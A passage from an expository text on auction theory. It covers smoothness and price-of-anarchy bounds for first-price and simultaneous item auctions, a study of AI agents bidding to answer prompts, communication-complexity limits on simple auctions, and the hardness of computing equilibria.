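In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so on average the bidders' actual payoffs also add up to at least the right-hand side. Welfare is the bidders' payoffs plus the price, so adding p to both sides shows that average welfare is at least half the average highest value.

The inequality above is an example of smoothness. In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) call a mechanism (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all values, the bidders have deviations whose payoffs add up to at least λ times the best welfare minus μ times the revenue, whatever the bids are. Every equilibrium then achieves at least λ/max(1, μ) of the best welfare. The half-value deviation makes the first-price auction (½, 1)-smooth.

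A bidder needs to know only her own value to carry out the deviation, so the proof works even if she does not know whether her value is the highest, or if values are correlated. The bound holds for every set of rival bids, so it still holds on average when those bids are random or coordinated. It therefore covers coarse correlated equilibria, and a similar argument extends it to several auctions run at once.

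### From one half to 63%

The half-value deviation often earns more than the proof gives it credit for. If the bidder's value is 1 and the highest rival bid is 0.4, she earns 0.5 by switching, while the proof counts only 0.1. A random deviation removes this slack. Let her draw a bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − x). These densities add up to 1. Winning with a bid of x earns her v − x, which cancels the density, so if the highest rival bid is q, she expects

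∫ (v − x) · 1/(v − x) dx, for x from q to (1 − 1/e)v, which equals (1 − 1/e)v − q.

If q is above that range, she earns 0, which is more than the formula gives. The auction is therefore (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, and every equilibrium achieves at least 63.2% of the best welfare.

Syrgkanis showed in 2014 that this guarantee is tight for correlated values. The following example reaches it. Carol values the item at 1. Her two rivals both have the same value t, which is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e, so t is 0 with probability 1/e. Both rivals bid t, and neither can do better, because a lower bid loses to the other rival and a higher bid could win only at a loss.

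Any bid x in this range wins for Carol with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) and earns her 1 − x if it wins, so her expected payoff is always 1/e. Bidding 0 is therefore a best reply, assuming she wins ties at 0. She then gets the item only when t is 0. Average welfare is 1/e from Carol's wins plus 1 − 2/e from her rivals' wins, or 1 − 1/e in total. Always giving her the item would achieve 1.

### Uncertainty and unpriced effects on others

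In *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue*, Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2014) split the smoothness proof into two parts that measure different sources of loss. Both parts use the critical bid, the lowest bid with which a given bidder would win.

The first measure is individual efficiency. An equilibrium has individual efficiency η if each bidder's payoff plus the average critical bid she faces is at least η times her value. If she knows exactly what her rivals will bid, η is 1. For example, a bidder with value 30 who faces a critical bid of 20 bids 20, wins the tie and earns 10, so her payoff plus the critical bid equals her value. When she is unsure of the rival bids, she may bid too little and lose, or bid more than she needs to win.

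The bidder's equilibrium payoff u limits how much harm this uncertainty can do. A bid of x wins with probability at most u/(v − x), since otherwise she would do better by bidding x. This limits how often the critical bid is low, so its average is at least v − u + u·ln(u/v). The sum of her payoff and the average critical bid is therefore at least v + u·ln(u/v), which is smallest at u = v/e, where it equals (1 − 1/e)v. Carol is in exactly this position in the example above.

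Competitive efficiency depends only on the auction's rules. An auction in which winners pay their bids has competitive efficiency μ if, for any set of bids, revenue is at least μ times the highest welfare possible if each bidder's value were her critical bid. Suppose three bidders bid 5, 10 and 15 for one item. Their critical bids are 15, 15 and 10. Only one bidder can win, so the highest possible welfare with these values is 15, which equals the revenue. In any first-price auction of one item, revenue is the winning bid and no critical bid exceeds it, so μ is 1.

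The welfare guarantee is the product μη. Summing the individual-efficiency inequality over the bidders served in the welfare-maximizing allocation shows that their payoffs plus their average critical bids are at least η times the maximum welfare. Those critical bids total at most the revenue divided by μ, so payoffs plus revenue/μ are at least η times the maximum welfare. Since payoffs and revenue add up to welfare, welfare is at least μη times the maximum.

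Competitive efficiency is low when a winner's price does not reflect what others lose because she won. With one item, she keeps it from one person who should have had it, and she pays at least that person's bid. If she wins a bundle that many others wanted parts of, her price may cover only a small part of their loss.

Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2023), in *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria*, conclude that competitive efficiency is the main thing that separates good auctions from bad ones, while individual efficiency is always fairly high. Individual efficiency η is at least 1 − 1/e in every auction where winners pay their bids, so a designer needs to work out only the competitive efficiency μ, which she can do from fixed bids without solving for any equilibrium.

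### Independent values

Carol's example depends on correlated values, which smoothness proofs allow. Her rivals always share the same value, so competition between them pushes their bids up to that value. A rival with an independent value would bid less than her value. If she then won when another bidder valued the item more, her value would be higher than the price, so less welfare would be lost.

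*An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018) turned this observation into a proof. Suppose bidder i has value 1 and bids 0.3, and bidder j beats her with a bid of 0.4. If their values are independent, the chance that everyone else bids below a given amount is the same for both. Bidder i prefers 0.3 to 0.4, which limits how much the extra 0.1 can raise the chance of beating everyone else. Bidder j prefers 0.4, so she must value the item enough to pay for that small improvement.

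The bound on j's value depends on where i's value falls in its own distribution. j's value must be at least 0.475 if i's value is the median, and at least 0.74 if it is at the 90th percentile. The smoothness proof counts only the 0.4 that j pays. Adding up these improvements over all values and bidders raises the guarantee to 74.3%.

A gap remained between the proven lower bound and the worst known example, by Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2014), in which the equilibrium achieves 86.9% of the optimal welfare. Jin and Lu (2022) closed the gap in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* by proving that the price of anarchy is exactly 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%.

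Jin and Lu search over bid distributions instead of value distributions. Independent values lead to independent bids, and the bid distributions are enough to recover the values behind them. If G(b) is the probability that all of a bidder's rivals bid below b, then her value when she bids b is

φ(b) = b + G(b)/G′(b).

This condition gave Alice's value above. Computing values from bids therefore takes one formula, but finding bids from values requires solving for an equilibrium.

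Each bidder now corresponds to a curve that shows her value at each bid. Jin and Lu change these curves step by step, making sure at each step that the welfare ratio gets no better:

1. They approximate the curves by staircases and shift them so that the lowest winning bid is 0.
2. They cut the curves up and rearrange the pieces so that one bidder has the highest value at every bid.
3. They remove the steps in this top bidder's staircase one at a time. Each removal offers two possible simpler auctions, and Jin and Lu show that at least one of them is no more efficient than the auction they started with.
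4. Once the top bidder has a single fixed value, they replace all her rivals with a large crowd of identical small bidders, none of whom has much chance of winning alone.

What remains is to find the top bidder's worst bid distribution, which the calculus of variations gives exactly.

In the resulting worst case, a strong bidder values the item at 1, and the highest value in the crowd is at most 1 − 2/e², about 0.73. For t between 1 and 2, a crowd member with value 1 − t·e^(2−2t) bids 1 − t²·e^(2−2t). The strong bidder earns 4/e² on average, about 0.54, from any bid between 0 and 0.46. She randomises over this range and bids 0 a quarter of the time. The crowd wins about a third of the auctions, and the winner's value in those auctions averages 0.59 instead of 1. The expected welfare loss is (2/e²) ∫ (t − 1) dt over t from 1 to 2, which is 1/e².

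Even with only two bidders, changing one bidder's value can make the auction inefficient. If Alice's value is 2 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 1, Alice can bid 1 and always win, which is efficient. If her value is 1 instead, no equilibrium is efficient. In the simplest equilibrium, she bids at random between 1/2 and 3/4. When Bob's value is 3/4, for example, he bids 2/3 and wins 55% of the time. Welfare in this equilibrium is 96.3% of the best possible.

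The worst-case auction also has a fully efficient equilibrium, but Jin and Lu show in their companion paper that choosing a better equilibrium does not always avoid the loss. They change the worst case slightly so that only the inefficient equilibrium remains, and the ratio stays as close to 86.5% as they like. The price of stability therefore equals the price of anarchy, at 86.5% for independent values and 63.2% for correlated ones. In the second-price auction, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 0.

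### Correlated and coarse play

The guarantees change again when bids may be correlated. This table gives the worst-case share of the best welfare for each type of equilibrium, from results collected by Jin and Lu. Where two numbers appear, the exact value was unknown when they wrote.

| Equilibrium | Known values | Independent values | Correlated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash or Bayes-Nash | 100% | 86.5% | 63.2% |
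| Correlated | 100% | 63.2% to 86.5% | 63.2% |
| Coarse correlated | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Coarse correlated, no overbidding | 81.4% | 63.2% to 81.4% | 63.2% |

Feldman and colleagues show why correlated equilibria lose no welfare when values are known. Suppose the price were sometimes below the second-highest value. Then at the lowest prices, one of the two bidders with the highest values would win at most half the time. Whenever the coordinator recommended a low bid to her, she could gain by bidding slightly more, since she would win all of those auctions and pay only slightly more in each. So the price never falls below the second-highest value, and at such prices only a bidder with the highest value wins.

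In a coarse equilibrium, a bidder has to commit to one bid for every auction, and a bid high enough to win the low-priced ones would also win others at prices where she earns little. In the worst case without overbidding, two bidders with values of 1 and 0.73 submit identical bids, drawn at random. The coordinator breaks the ties so that the bidder with value 1 gets the item only 32% of the time.

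Revenue can fall much further than welfare. Suppose both bidders value the item at 1 and always submit identical bids, drawn from the distribution that Carol's rivals use, and each wins half the time. Each earns 1/e, and no fixed bid would earn more. Welfare is optimal, but revenue is 1 − 2/e, about 26% of the item's value. Feldman and colleagues prove that coarse equilibria always give the seller at least this share of the second-highest value. They describe such losses as a kind of self-sustaining implicit collusion.

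More competition makes this collusion much harder. With n bidders who all have the same value, the lowest possible revenue is a fraction 1 − n/e^(n−1) of that value, which is 59% for three bidders, 80% for four and 91% for five. Linchen Zhang's *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) studies the case in which the item is worth the same unknown amount to everyone and bidders may have any information about it. There too, the seller always earns some revenue under coarse play, and the guaranteed revenue rises with the number of bidders.

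### AI agents bidding for prompts

The worst cases above require particular distributions, so in practice it matters how close real markets come to them. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this for markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The winner pays its bid, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus the cost of answering. Most earlier proposals for such markets used second-price or VCG rules, because these make truthful bidding a dominant strategy.

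Trivedi and colleagues prove that the guarantee improves when several agents are good at the same prompts. Suppose at least two bidders always value the prompt at α times the average highest value or more. They call this a competitive floor. Competition between these two keeps the winning bid at or above the floor, and the usual argument secures a 1 − 1/e share of whatever welfare lies above it. The guarantee becomes

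(1 − 1/e) + α/e.

With α = 0.5 this is 82%, and it approaches 100% as α approaches 1.

A floor that holds on every prompt is unrealistic, since some prompts are suited to only one model. If m bidders reach the floor except with probability ε, the guarantee is

(1 − 1/e) + α · (1/e − S), where S = (m·ε^(m−1) − (m−1)·ε^m)^(1/m),

as long as S is below 1/e. Otherwise the guarantee stays at 63%. Suppose the floor is 90% of the average highest value and fails 10% of the time. With m = 2, the guarantee is still 63%. It is 74% with m = 4 and 84% with m = 16. A single close rival who is sometimes absent therefore adds nothing to the guarantee, because the strongest bidder can shade heavily in the hope that the rival is missing.

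Values for a prompt tend to rise and fall together because some prompts are easy for every model and others are hard. Much of this correlation may disappear once bidders can see the prompt. Trivedi and colleagues also prove that the 86.5% guarantee for independent values weakens gradually as values move away from independence given the prompt. The proof does not give a rate that is easy to apply, and the error grows with the largest possible value.

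They then simulated a market with EmbedLLM, a public dataset of more than 30,000 prompts with scored answers from 112 language models, of which they used 110. They used each model's results on the 16 most similar prompts to estimate its chance of answering a prompt correctly, then subtracted a cost proportional to the model's size. They sorted prompts into 20 groups, told each bidder the prompt's group and its own value, and computed approximate equilibria by letting bidders repeatedly adjust their bids to one another's. For a harsher test, they also had each bidder choose the bid that was worst for welfare among those that gave it at least 95% of its best payoff.

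| Way of choosing a model | Share of best welfare, all prompts | Share on its worst group |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| The best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| The best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, harsher test | 98.8% | 93.0% |

The auction does better than choosing one model per group because each agent bases its bid on its own estimate for the specific prompt, so a specialist can win the prompts on which the group's best model is weak. The competitive-floor bound for this market is 79.9%, well above 63% but well below what the auction achieved.

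The cause of the losses is clearer in small markets. Trivedi and colleagues assembled groups of four models with almost the same maximum possible welfare. In the harsher test, a group of four similar general-purpose models lost 0.4% of that welfare. A group with one general-purpose model and three weak or specialised ones lost 5.1%, because the general-purpose model often had no close rival and the winner's bid was on average 29% below its value. Replacing one of the weak models with another general-purpose model cut the loss to 0.8%.

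This suggests that a platform could easily improve the guarantee by entering a model of its own. If the platform announces its model's value for each prompt and bids that value, the bid acts as a minimum price. The guarantee then rises by 1/e times the ratio of the model's average value to the average highest value. The model needs to be good only on average, which is not enough for the two-bidder floor.

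The simulation is encouraging about first-price auctions among many comparable bidders, but it uses estimated values and bidders designed to be close to equilibrium. Agents that are still learning, or that follow crude rules, could do better or worse. The evidence for near-independence also partly reflects how the values were estimated, because a model's value for a prompt is its average result on similar prompts, which favours the prompt as a predictor. The prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only 5 percentage points more. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not measure the distance from independence that their theorem uses.

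### What a seller gives up, and why she may not mind

The second-price auction would have achieved full welfare in all of these examples if bidders had played their dominant strategies. A designer who cares only about welfare and trusts bidders to be truthful has no reason to choose the first-price auction. In the worst case, the first-price auction loses 13.5% of welfare with independent values and 37% with correlated ones. In the examples with ordinary distributions, it loses a few percent or less.

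Sellers also care about revenue, and the first-price auction can do better on that measure. When two bidders' values are both uniform between 0 and 1, both auctions bring in 1/3 on average. With Alice and Bob, whose ranges differ, the second-price auction brings in the average of the lower value, which is 5/12, or 0.417. The first-price auction wastes 2% of the welfare but brings in 0.459, which is 10% more, because Alice bids aggressively against a stronger rival. Some other unequal distributions favour the second-price auction.

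Trust is another reason, because a second-price auctioneer can invent a rival bid, while a bidder in a first-price auction knows in advance what she will pay if she wins. She cannot lose money by bidding below her value, whatever the others do, so she can take part safely even if she cannot work out the equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues think this simplicity is part of why some very large markets, such as display advertising, use first-price auctions.

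Second-price auctions are also easier to rig. Bidders who agree to let Alice win cheaply can play the inefficient equilibrium from the previous section, and none of them gains by deviating from it. In a first-price auction, Alice has to bid low to get the item cheaply, and any other bidder can take it from her by bidding slightly more.

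## Selling many items in separate simultaneous auctions

A seller with m different items can hold m sealed-bid auctions at the same time, one for each item. Every bidder submits m bids, and each item goes to its highest bidder, who pays her own bid in the first-price version and the second-highest bid in the second-price version. With 20 items, a bidder submits 20 numbers, whereas VCG would require about a million. Items on eBay sell roughly this way, often from different sellers who could not run a joint VCG auction.

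Bidders in separate auctions cannot express how the value of one item depends on which others they win. Suppose two sellers each hold a second-price auction for the same model of camera, and Alice wants one camera, which is worth 100 to her. With only one auction, she should bid 100. If she bids 100 in both, she may win both and pay up to 200. If she bids in only one, she may lose it to a high bidder while the other camera sells for 10. Her best bids depend on how she expects her rivals to bid, so running two truthful auctions at the same time does not produce a truthful mechanism.

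### Submodular, XOS and subadditive preferences

How much welfare this format loses depends on how bidders value bundles. Write v(S) for a bidder's value for a set of items S, and assume that extra items never lower it. Theorists distinguish three classes of preferences without complements, from the narrowest to the widest:

- Preferences are submodular if an item never adds more value to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it.
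- Preferences are XOS if they come from a collection of lists, each of which gives every item its own value. The bidder's value for a bundle is the highest total that any of the lists gives it.
- Preferences are subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

Suppose a musician values a guitar at 6, a piano at 5 and the pair at 8. Her preferences are submodular because the piano adds 5 on its own but only 2 once she has the guitar. They are XOS because her value for any set of items is the higher of its totals on two lists, one with 6 for the guitar and 2 for the piano, the other with 3 and 5. They are subadditive because 8 is less than 6 + 5. The three definitions always agree for two items but can differ for three or more.

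A collector has wall space for either one large painting, worth 3 to her, or two small ones, worth 2 each. Her preferences are XOS but not submodular. If she owns the large painting, a first small one adds nothing, but a second adds 1 because she can hang the pair instead. A bidder who values any one or two of three items at 1 and all three at 2 has preferences that are subadditive but not XOS. A list that gave the three items a total of 2 would have to give some pair more than the 1 it is worth to her.

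A left shoe and a right shoe fall outside all three classes, since the pair is worth far more than the two shoes separately.

### The exposure problem

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give the example of a telephone company that wants radio licences covering all of California and has no use for partial coverage. If the government sells the licences separately, the company may pay for most of them and fail to win the rest. Auction theorists call this risk the exposure problem.

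Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2011), in *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods*, show how much welfare separate first-price auctions can lose. Suppose a company values the full set of m licences at 1 and anything less at 0. A local firm needs any one licence and values it at v = 1/√m. Both know each other's values. With 10,000 licences, v is 0.01, so welfare is highest when the company gets them all.

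In one equilibrium, the firm picks a licence at random and bids on that one alone. Its bid is at most x with probability (m − 1)x/(1 − x), for x up to 1/m. The company bids the same amount on every licence, and this amount is at most y with probability (v − 1/m)/(v − y), for y up to 1/m. If the company bids y on everything, it always wins m − 1 licences, at a cost of (m − 1)y. It wins the last one with probability (m − 1)y/(1 − y) and then gains 1 − y. Its expected payoff is

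(m − 1)y/(1 − y) · (1 − y) − (m − 1)y = 0.

The company earns nothing on average from any such bid, so it may as well bid 0, which it does with probability 1 − 1/√m. With 10,000 licences, this happens 99% of the time. The firm then takes one licence, and the other 9,999 are worthless to the company. Expected welfare is at most 2/√m, which is 2% of the best possible in this example. Under VCG, the company would report its value of 1, win every licence and pay 0.01.

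Choosing a better equilibrium does not always help. Hassidim and colleagues prove that if the firm's value is somewhat higher, at √(log m / m), every equilibrium achieves at most about 3√(log m / m) of the best welfare, which is 11% for 10,000 licences. The company never bids more than 1 in total, so at least half of its bids are no higher than 2/m. The firm can therefore almost certainly win a licence cheaply by bidding slightly more than 2/m on a handful of random licences.

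These losses come from randomised bidding. If no bidder randomises in equilibrium, first-price item auctions are fully efficient whatever the preferences, because the winning bids act as market prices at which every bidder gets her favourite bundle. Often no such prices exist. In the example, the firm would buy a licence unless every price were at least v, and at those prices 10,000 licences would cost the company at least 100.

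### The composition theorem

In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that if each auction is (λ, μ)-smooth and every bidder has XOS preferences (which rule out complements) across the auctions, then the simultaneous auctions together are also (λ, μ)-smooth. A first-price auction of one item is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, so simultaneous first-price auctions of any number of items achieve at least 63.2% of the best possible welfare in every equilibrium.

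The proof builds a deviation for each bidder out of the single-item deviations. Assume for now that bidders know each other's values.

1. Take the allocation with the highest welfare, and let S be the bundle that Alice gets in it.
2. From the lists behind her XOS preferences, choose the one that gives S its full value, and write a_j for its value for item j. This list is her supporting additive valuation. Its values for the items in S add up to v(S), and for any other bundle its total is at most what the bundle is worth to her, because her value is the highest total over all lists.
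3. Let Alice bid on each item in S as if it were the only item for sale and she valued it at a_j. She draws a bid between 0 and (1 − 1/e)a_j, exactly as in the single-item proof, and bids 0 on everything else. On paper, item j then earns her at least (1 − 1/e)a_j − p_j on average, where p_j is the winning bid in equilibrium.
4. She may win only some of the items in S. What she wins is worth at least the sum of its listed values, so her true payoff is at least her payoff on paper, which is (1 − 1/e)v(S) minus the winning bids on S.
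5. Every item is in exactly one bidder's bundle, so adding up over the bidders gives (1 − 1/e) times the best welfare, minus the revenue.

The last line is the smoothness inequality for the whole sale. For example, if the best allocation gives the collector the two small paintings, her supporting values are 2 and 2, and she bids up to 1.26 on each. Winning only one does her no harm, since it is worth 2 to her on its own. The telephone company cannot protect itself this way, because any list of values that never overstates the value of an incomplete set gives every licence a value of 0.

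When values are private, Alice does not know which bundle she should get. She draws imaginary values for her rivals from the known distributions, finds the best allocation for those values and her own, and bids for the bundle it gives her. If values are independent, her imaginary rivals are statistically identical to the real ones, and her rivals' real bids do not depend on her values, so summing over bidders still gives the welfare guarantee on average. The argument fails when values are correlated. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the welfare share falls towards zero as the number of bidders grows. A single first-price auction keeps its 63% guarantee under correlation because the deviation used in its proof depends only on the bidder's own value.

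The theorem also applies to auctions other than first-price auctions of single items. All-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, are (½, 1)-smooth, so any number of them run simultaneously achieve at least half of the best welfare. A component auction may also sell several items, and a bidder may regard those items as complements as long as her preferences across auctions are XOS. A seller can therefore avoid the exposure problem for shoes by selling left and right shoes in the same auction.

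Holding the auctions one after another weakens the guarantee. Syrgkanis and Tardos show that if each bidder cares only about the best item she wins, a sequence of (λ, μ)-smooth auctions is (λ, μ + 1)-smooth, which gives a bound of 31.6% of the optimal welfare for first-price auctions. The bound is lower because a bidder who plans to deviate in the tenth auction has to follow her usual strategy in the first nine so that her rivals don't notice, and may have already paid for items she no longer needs.

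### Why 63% is the most that first-price item auctions can guarantee

Christodoulou, Kovács and colleagues (2013), in *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions*, construct equilibria with welfare arbitrarily close to 63.2% of the optimum, even though all bidders know each other's values and have submodular preferences. The smallest case has four items in a two-by-two grid. Alice gains 1 for each row where she owns an item, and Bob gains 1 for each column where he owns one. If Alice gets one diagonal and Bob the other, welfare is 4.

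In equilibrium, Alice picks one of the two columns at random and bids the same amount on both of its items, so she has a chance to win an item in each row. Bob picks a row at random and bids the same way on its two items. Each draws a bid that is at most x with probability x/(1 − x), for x up to 1/2. A bid of x on an item wins with probability 1/(2(1 − x)), so it earns 1/2 on average, whatever x is. Bidding on a second item in the same row would only add the risk that Alice pays twice for one gain. Alice's column and Bob's row always share one item, where they compete, and leave one item with no bids, so welfare is 3 out of a possible 4.

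With n bidders and an n-dimensional grid, the equilibrium's share of the optimal welfare is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 70.4% for three bidders and approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows. Welfare is lost because bidders fail to coordinate. They don't know where the others will bid, so they crowd onto some items and leave others alone.

### Subadditive bidders

The bidder who values one or two of three items at 1 and all three at 2 has no supporting additive valuation for the full set. The best list of item values whose sums never exceed her true values gives each item 0.5, for a total of 1.5 instead of 2. With m items, the total can fall short by a factor of about log m, which weakens the composition theorem's guarantee by the same factor. The resulting bound was the best known until 2012.

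Feldman and colleagues avoid lists altogether. Let S again be the bundle Alice should get, and let p be the highest rival bids on its items, which vary at random in equilibrium. Alice draws a fresh set of bids q from the same distribution as p and bids q. She wins the items where q is higher than p. If the two sets of bids changed places, she would win exactly the remaining items (ties aside). By subadditivity, the two groups of items are together worth at least v(S) to her. Since p and q have the same distribution, both groups have the same expected value, so the group she wins is worth at least v(S)/2 on average. She pays at most the total of q, which on average equals the total of p. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

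½ · v(S) − (expected highest rival bids on S).

Adding this up over all bidders shows that welfare is at least half the best possible. Alice's deviation copies the distribution of bids in the particular equilibrium, so the proof is not a smoothness proof, which would require deviations that don't depend on the equilibrium.

One half is also the most that first-price item auctions can guarantee here. Christodoulou and colleagues adapt the telephone company example. The company now values any incomplete set of licences at 1 and the full set at 2. Its preferences are then subadditive, since the last licence is never worth more than it would be alone. The bid distributions from the earlier example again form an equilibrium. With 10,000 licences, the company still bids 0 on everything 99% of the time and so loses one licence to the firm, which cuts the company's value from 2 to 1. Expected welfare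 is at most 1.02 out of a possible 2.

### The second-price version

In second-price item auctions, Alice can bid her supporting value a_j on each item j in S. She wins item j whenever a_j is above the highest rival bid and pays that bid, so her payoff is at least v(S) minus the highest bids on S. Summing over all bidders shows that their total payoff in equilibrium is at least the best possible welfare minus the sum of the winning bids. If bidders do not overbid, equilibrium welfare is at least half the best possible welfare, for the same reason as with a single item. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira proved this for XOS bidders in 2008.

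Equilibrium welfare in second-price auctions can fall to half the optimum, as in the following example. Alice wants one item and values A at 2 and B at 1, while Bob wants one item and values A at 1 and B at 2. Alice bids 1 on B and nothing on A, and Bob bids 1 on A and nothing on B. Each gets the less suitable item for free and earns 1. Winning the better item would cost 1 and also leave a payoff of 1, so neither gains by deviating. Welfare is 2, while the optimum is 4. In first-price auctions, fixed bids cannot produce this outcome in equilibrium, because Bob would need to bid only a small amount to win A, and Alice could outbid him by paying barely more.

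For subadditive bidders, Feldman and colleagues prove that equilibrium welfare is at least 25% of the maximum. They also give an example with two bidders and six items in which it is 48.5%, so the best possible guarantee is between 25% and 48.5%.

The no-overbidding assumption is harder to defend here than for a single item, where bidding above one's value is a dominated strategy. The strict form covers every bundle, so Alice, who wants one camera worth 100, could not bid 100 on each of two cameras, although this might be sensible if she expected to win only one. The form that applies only on average allows this. But Syrgkanis and Tardos point out that overbidding is not always dominated when several auctions run at once, and that some very inefficient equilibria survive even after removing every dominated strategy.

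### Roughgarden's barrier

A different format might do better than one that takes a separate bid for each item. In 2014, Tim Roughgarden found a way to prove limits on how well any reasonably simple auction can do, using communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each knows only part of the input.

An auction's simplicity in this sense depends on its number of strategies. If bids are whole numbers from 0 to B, a bidder in m separate auctions has (B + 1)^m strategies, which is exponential in m. A bidder in VCG reports 2^m numbers and so has about (B + 1)^(2^m) strategies, which is doubly exponential. Roughgarden's theorem applies to every auction in which the number of strategies grows more slowly than doubly exponentially in m. His lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), present the argument.

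An equilibrium can serve as evidence that no allocation has high welfare. Suppose the best allocation is worth 50, and an outsider who knows everybody's preferences wants to convince the bidders that no allocation is worth 100. The outsider sends them an approximate equilibrium of the auction. Each bidder can check from her own preferences that she would gain almost nothing by deviating, and together they can add up the expected welfare, which is at most 50. If the auction guaranteed 63% of the best welfare, this would prove that no allocation is worth 100, because otherwise every equilibrium would have welfare of at least 63.

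For a simple auction, this evidence is short because an approximate equilibrium always exists in which each bidder randomises over a short list of strategies, and naming one of (B + 1)^m strategies takes only about m · log(B + 1) bits. For several classes of preferences, however, theorists have proved that any evidence distinguishing a high maximum welfare from a low one must be exponentially long, so the auction's guarantee cannot be as good as assumed.

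The table puts these limits beside the results for item auctions, with independent values throughout.

| Preferences | First-price item auctions | Second-price item auctions, no overbidding | Limit for every simple auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | 63.2% | 50% | 81.6% |
| XOS | 63.2% | 50% | 63.2% |
| Subadditive | 50% | 25% to 48.5% | 50% |
| General | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

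For XOS and subadditive bidders, no simple auction has a better guarantee than separate first-price auctions. With general preferences, no simple auction guarantees any fixed share of the best welfare once there are many items, so a seller of strong complements who wants a guarantee has to allow package bids. Bidders with submodular preferences can find an allocation with slightly more than 63.2% of the best welfare using modest communication, so communication limits can't be used to show that first-price auctions are optimal for them. Roughgarden and colleagues list the best guarantee for a simple auction in the submodular case as an open question.

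Optimality in this sense can be a modest achievement. With two bidders, a seller who ignores the bids and gives all the items to one of them on a coin flip gets at least half of the best welfare on average, and neither bidder has a reason to lie. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate*, proved that for two subadditive bidders, beating one half by any fixed margin takes an exponential amount of communication. Combined with a version of Roughgarden's theorem, this result makes first-price item auctions optimal for any number of subadditive bidders. For two bidders, it also makes the coin flip optimal. The two differ in typical cases because the auction can respond to what bidders want, but the worst-case ratio does not measure that difference. With n bidders, the random giveaway guarantees only 1/n of the best welfare, while the auction still guarantees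 half.

### Can bidders find these equilibria?

All of these guarantees assume that bidders reach an equilibrium, which may be too hard to compute even when only one item is for sale. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and Giannakopoulos, 2024) studies single-item auctions in which values and bids come from finite sets and bidders may hold different beliefs about one another. It proves that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete, that is, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known fast algorithm. Deciding whether an equilibrium without randomised bids exists is NP-complete.

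Yang Cai and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2014 that computing a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of simultaneous second-price auctions is intractable even for bidders with simple preferences. In *On the Complexity of Computing an Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions* (2014), Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg study a less demanding problem, in which values are known and the goal is to find an equilibrium with good welfare where bidders do not randomize. For submodular bidders, this is in many settings essentially as easy as finding a good allocation when everyone is honest. For subadditive bidders, finding such an equilibrium takes exponential communication. They leave the question open for XOS bidders but show that a fast method would have to work very differently from existing ones.

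These results count against equilibrium as a literal prediction. The usual reply is that the welfare guarantees do not need an equilibrium, because smoothness proofs also cover repeated auctions in which each bidder learns from experience and ends up with no regret, meaning that no fixed set of bids would have earned her more on average over all the rounds. Standard learning algorithms achieve this by keeping a score for every possible strategy.

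Keeping such scores is impractical when there are many items. With 20 items and 11 possible bids on each, a bidder would need about 7 × 10²⁰ scores. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee no regret in simultaneous second-price auctions, even for bidders who want only one item, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions.

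One response is to require no envy instead of no regret. A bidder has no envy if her average payoff is at least what she would have earned by buying any one fixed bundle in every round at that round's prices. For XOS bidders, this is a weaker condition than no regret, because a fixed bid equal to the supporting values of a bundle S always earns at least v(S) minus the prices. The welfare proof uses only this weaker condition. If each bidder does at least as well as she would by buying her bundle in the best allocation, the payoffs add up to at least the best welfare minus the winning bids, and without overbidding the guarantee of one half follows as before.

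A bidder can reach no envy with a fast algorithm, provided she can work out her favourite bundle at given prices. In each round she adds random noise to the past prices, finds the bundle she would most like to buy at the resulting prices, and bids that bundle's supporting values. Finding the bundle is easy in small cases but can be hard when preferences are complicated.

*Smoothness for Simultaneous Composition of Mechanisms with Admission* (2015) considers bidders who can enter each auction only in some rounds. A bidder can run a single learning algorithm across all rounds instead of learning a separate strategy for every combination of open auctions. This takes much less computation, and welfare remains reasonably good.

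These replies support the guarantee of one half for XOS bidders in second-price auctions better than they support the guarantee of one half for subadditive bidders. The no-envy algorithm relies on supporting values, which subadditive bidders may not have. The deviation that Feldman and colleagues use requires a bidder to know the distribution of her rivals' bids.

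## Combinatorial auctions when communication is limited

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on whole bundles, so the telephone company from the previous section could bid for all the licences at once, with no risk of paying for a useless part of the set. VCG would be ideal, but it needs an exactly optimal allocation and each bidder's value for every bundle. A seller who can't run it can look for another truthful mechanism, which usually means accepting a worse allocation. Or she can use a mechanism that isn't truthful and rely on what bidders do in equilibrium.

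### Bidders who each want one bundle

A single-minded bidder wants one particular bundle and gets no value from a set that is missing any item in it. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham mention a report that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand were nearly single-minded, because each typically wanted all the locations in one area.

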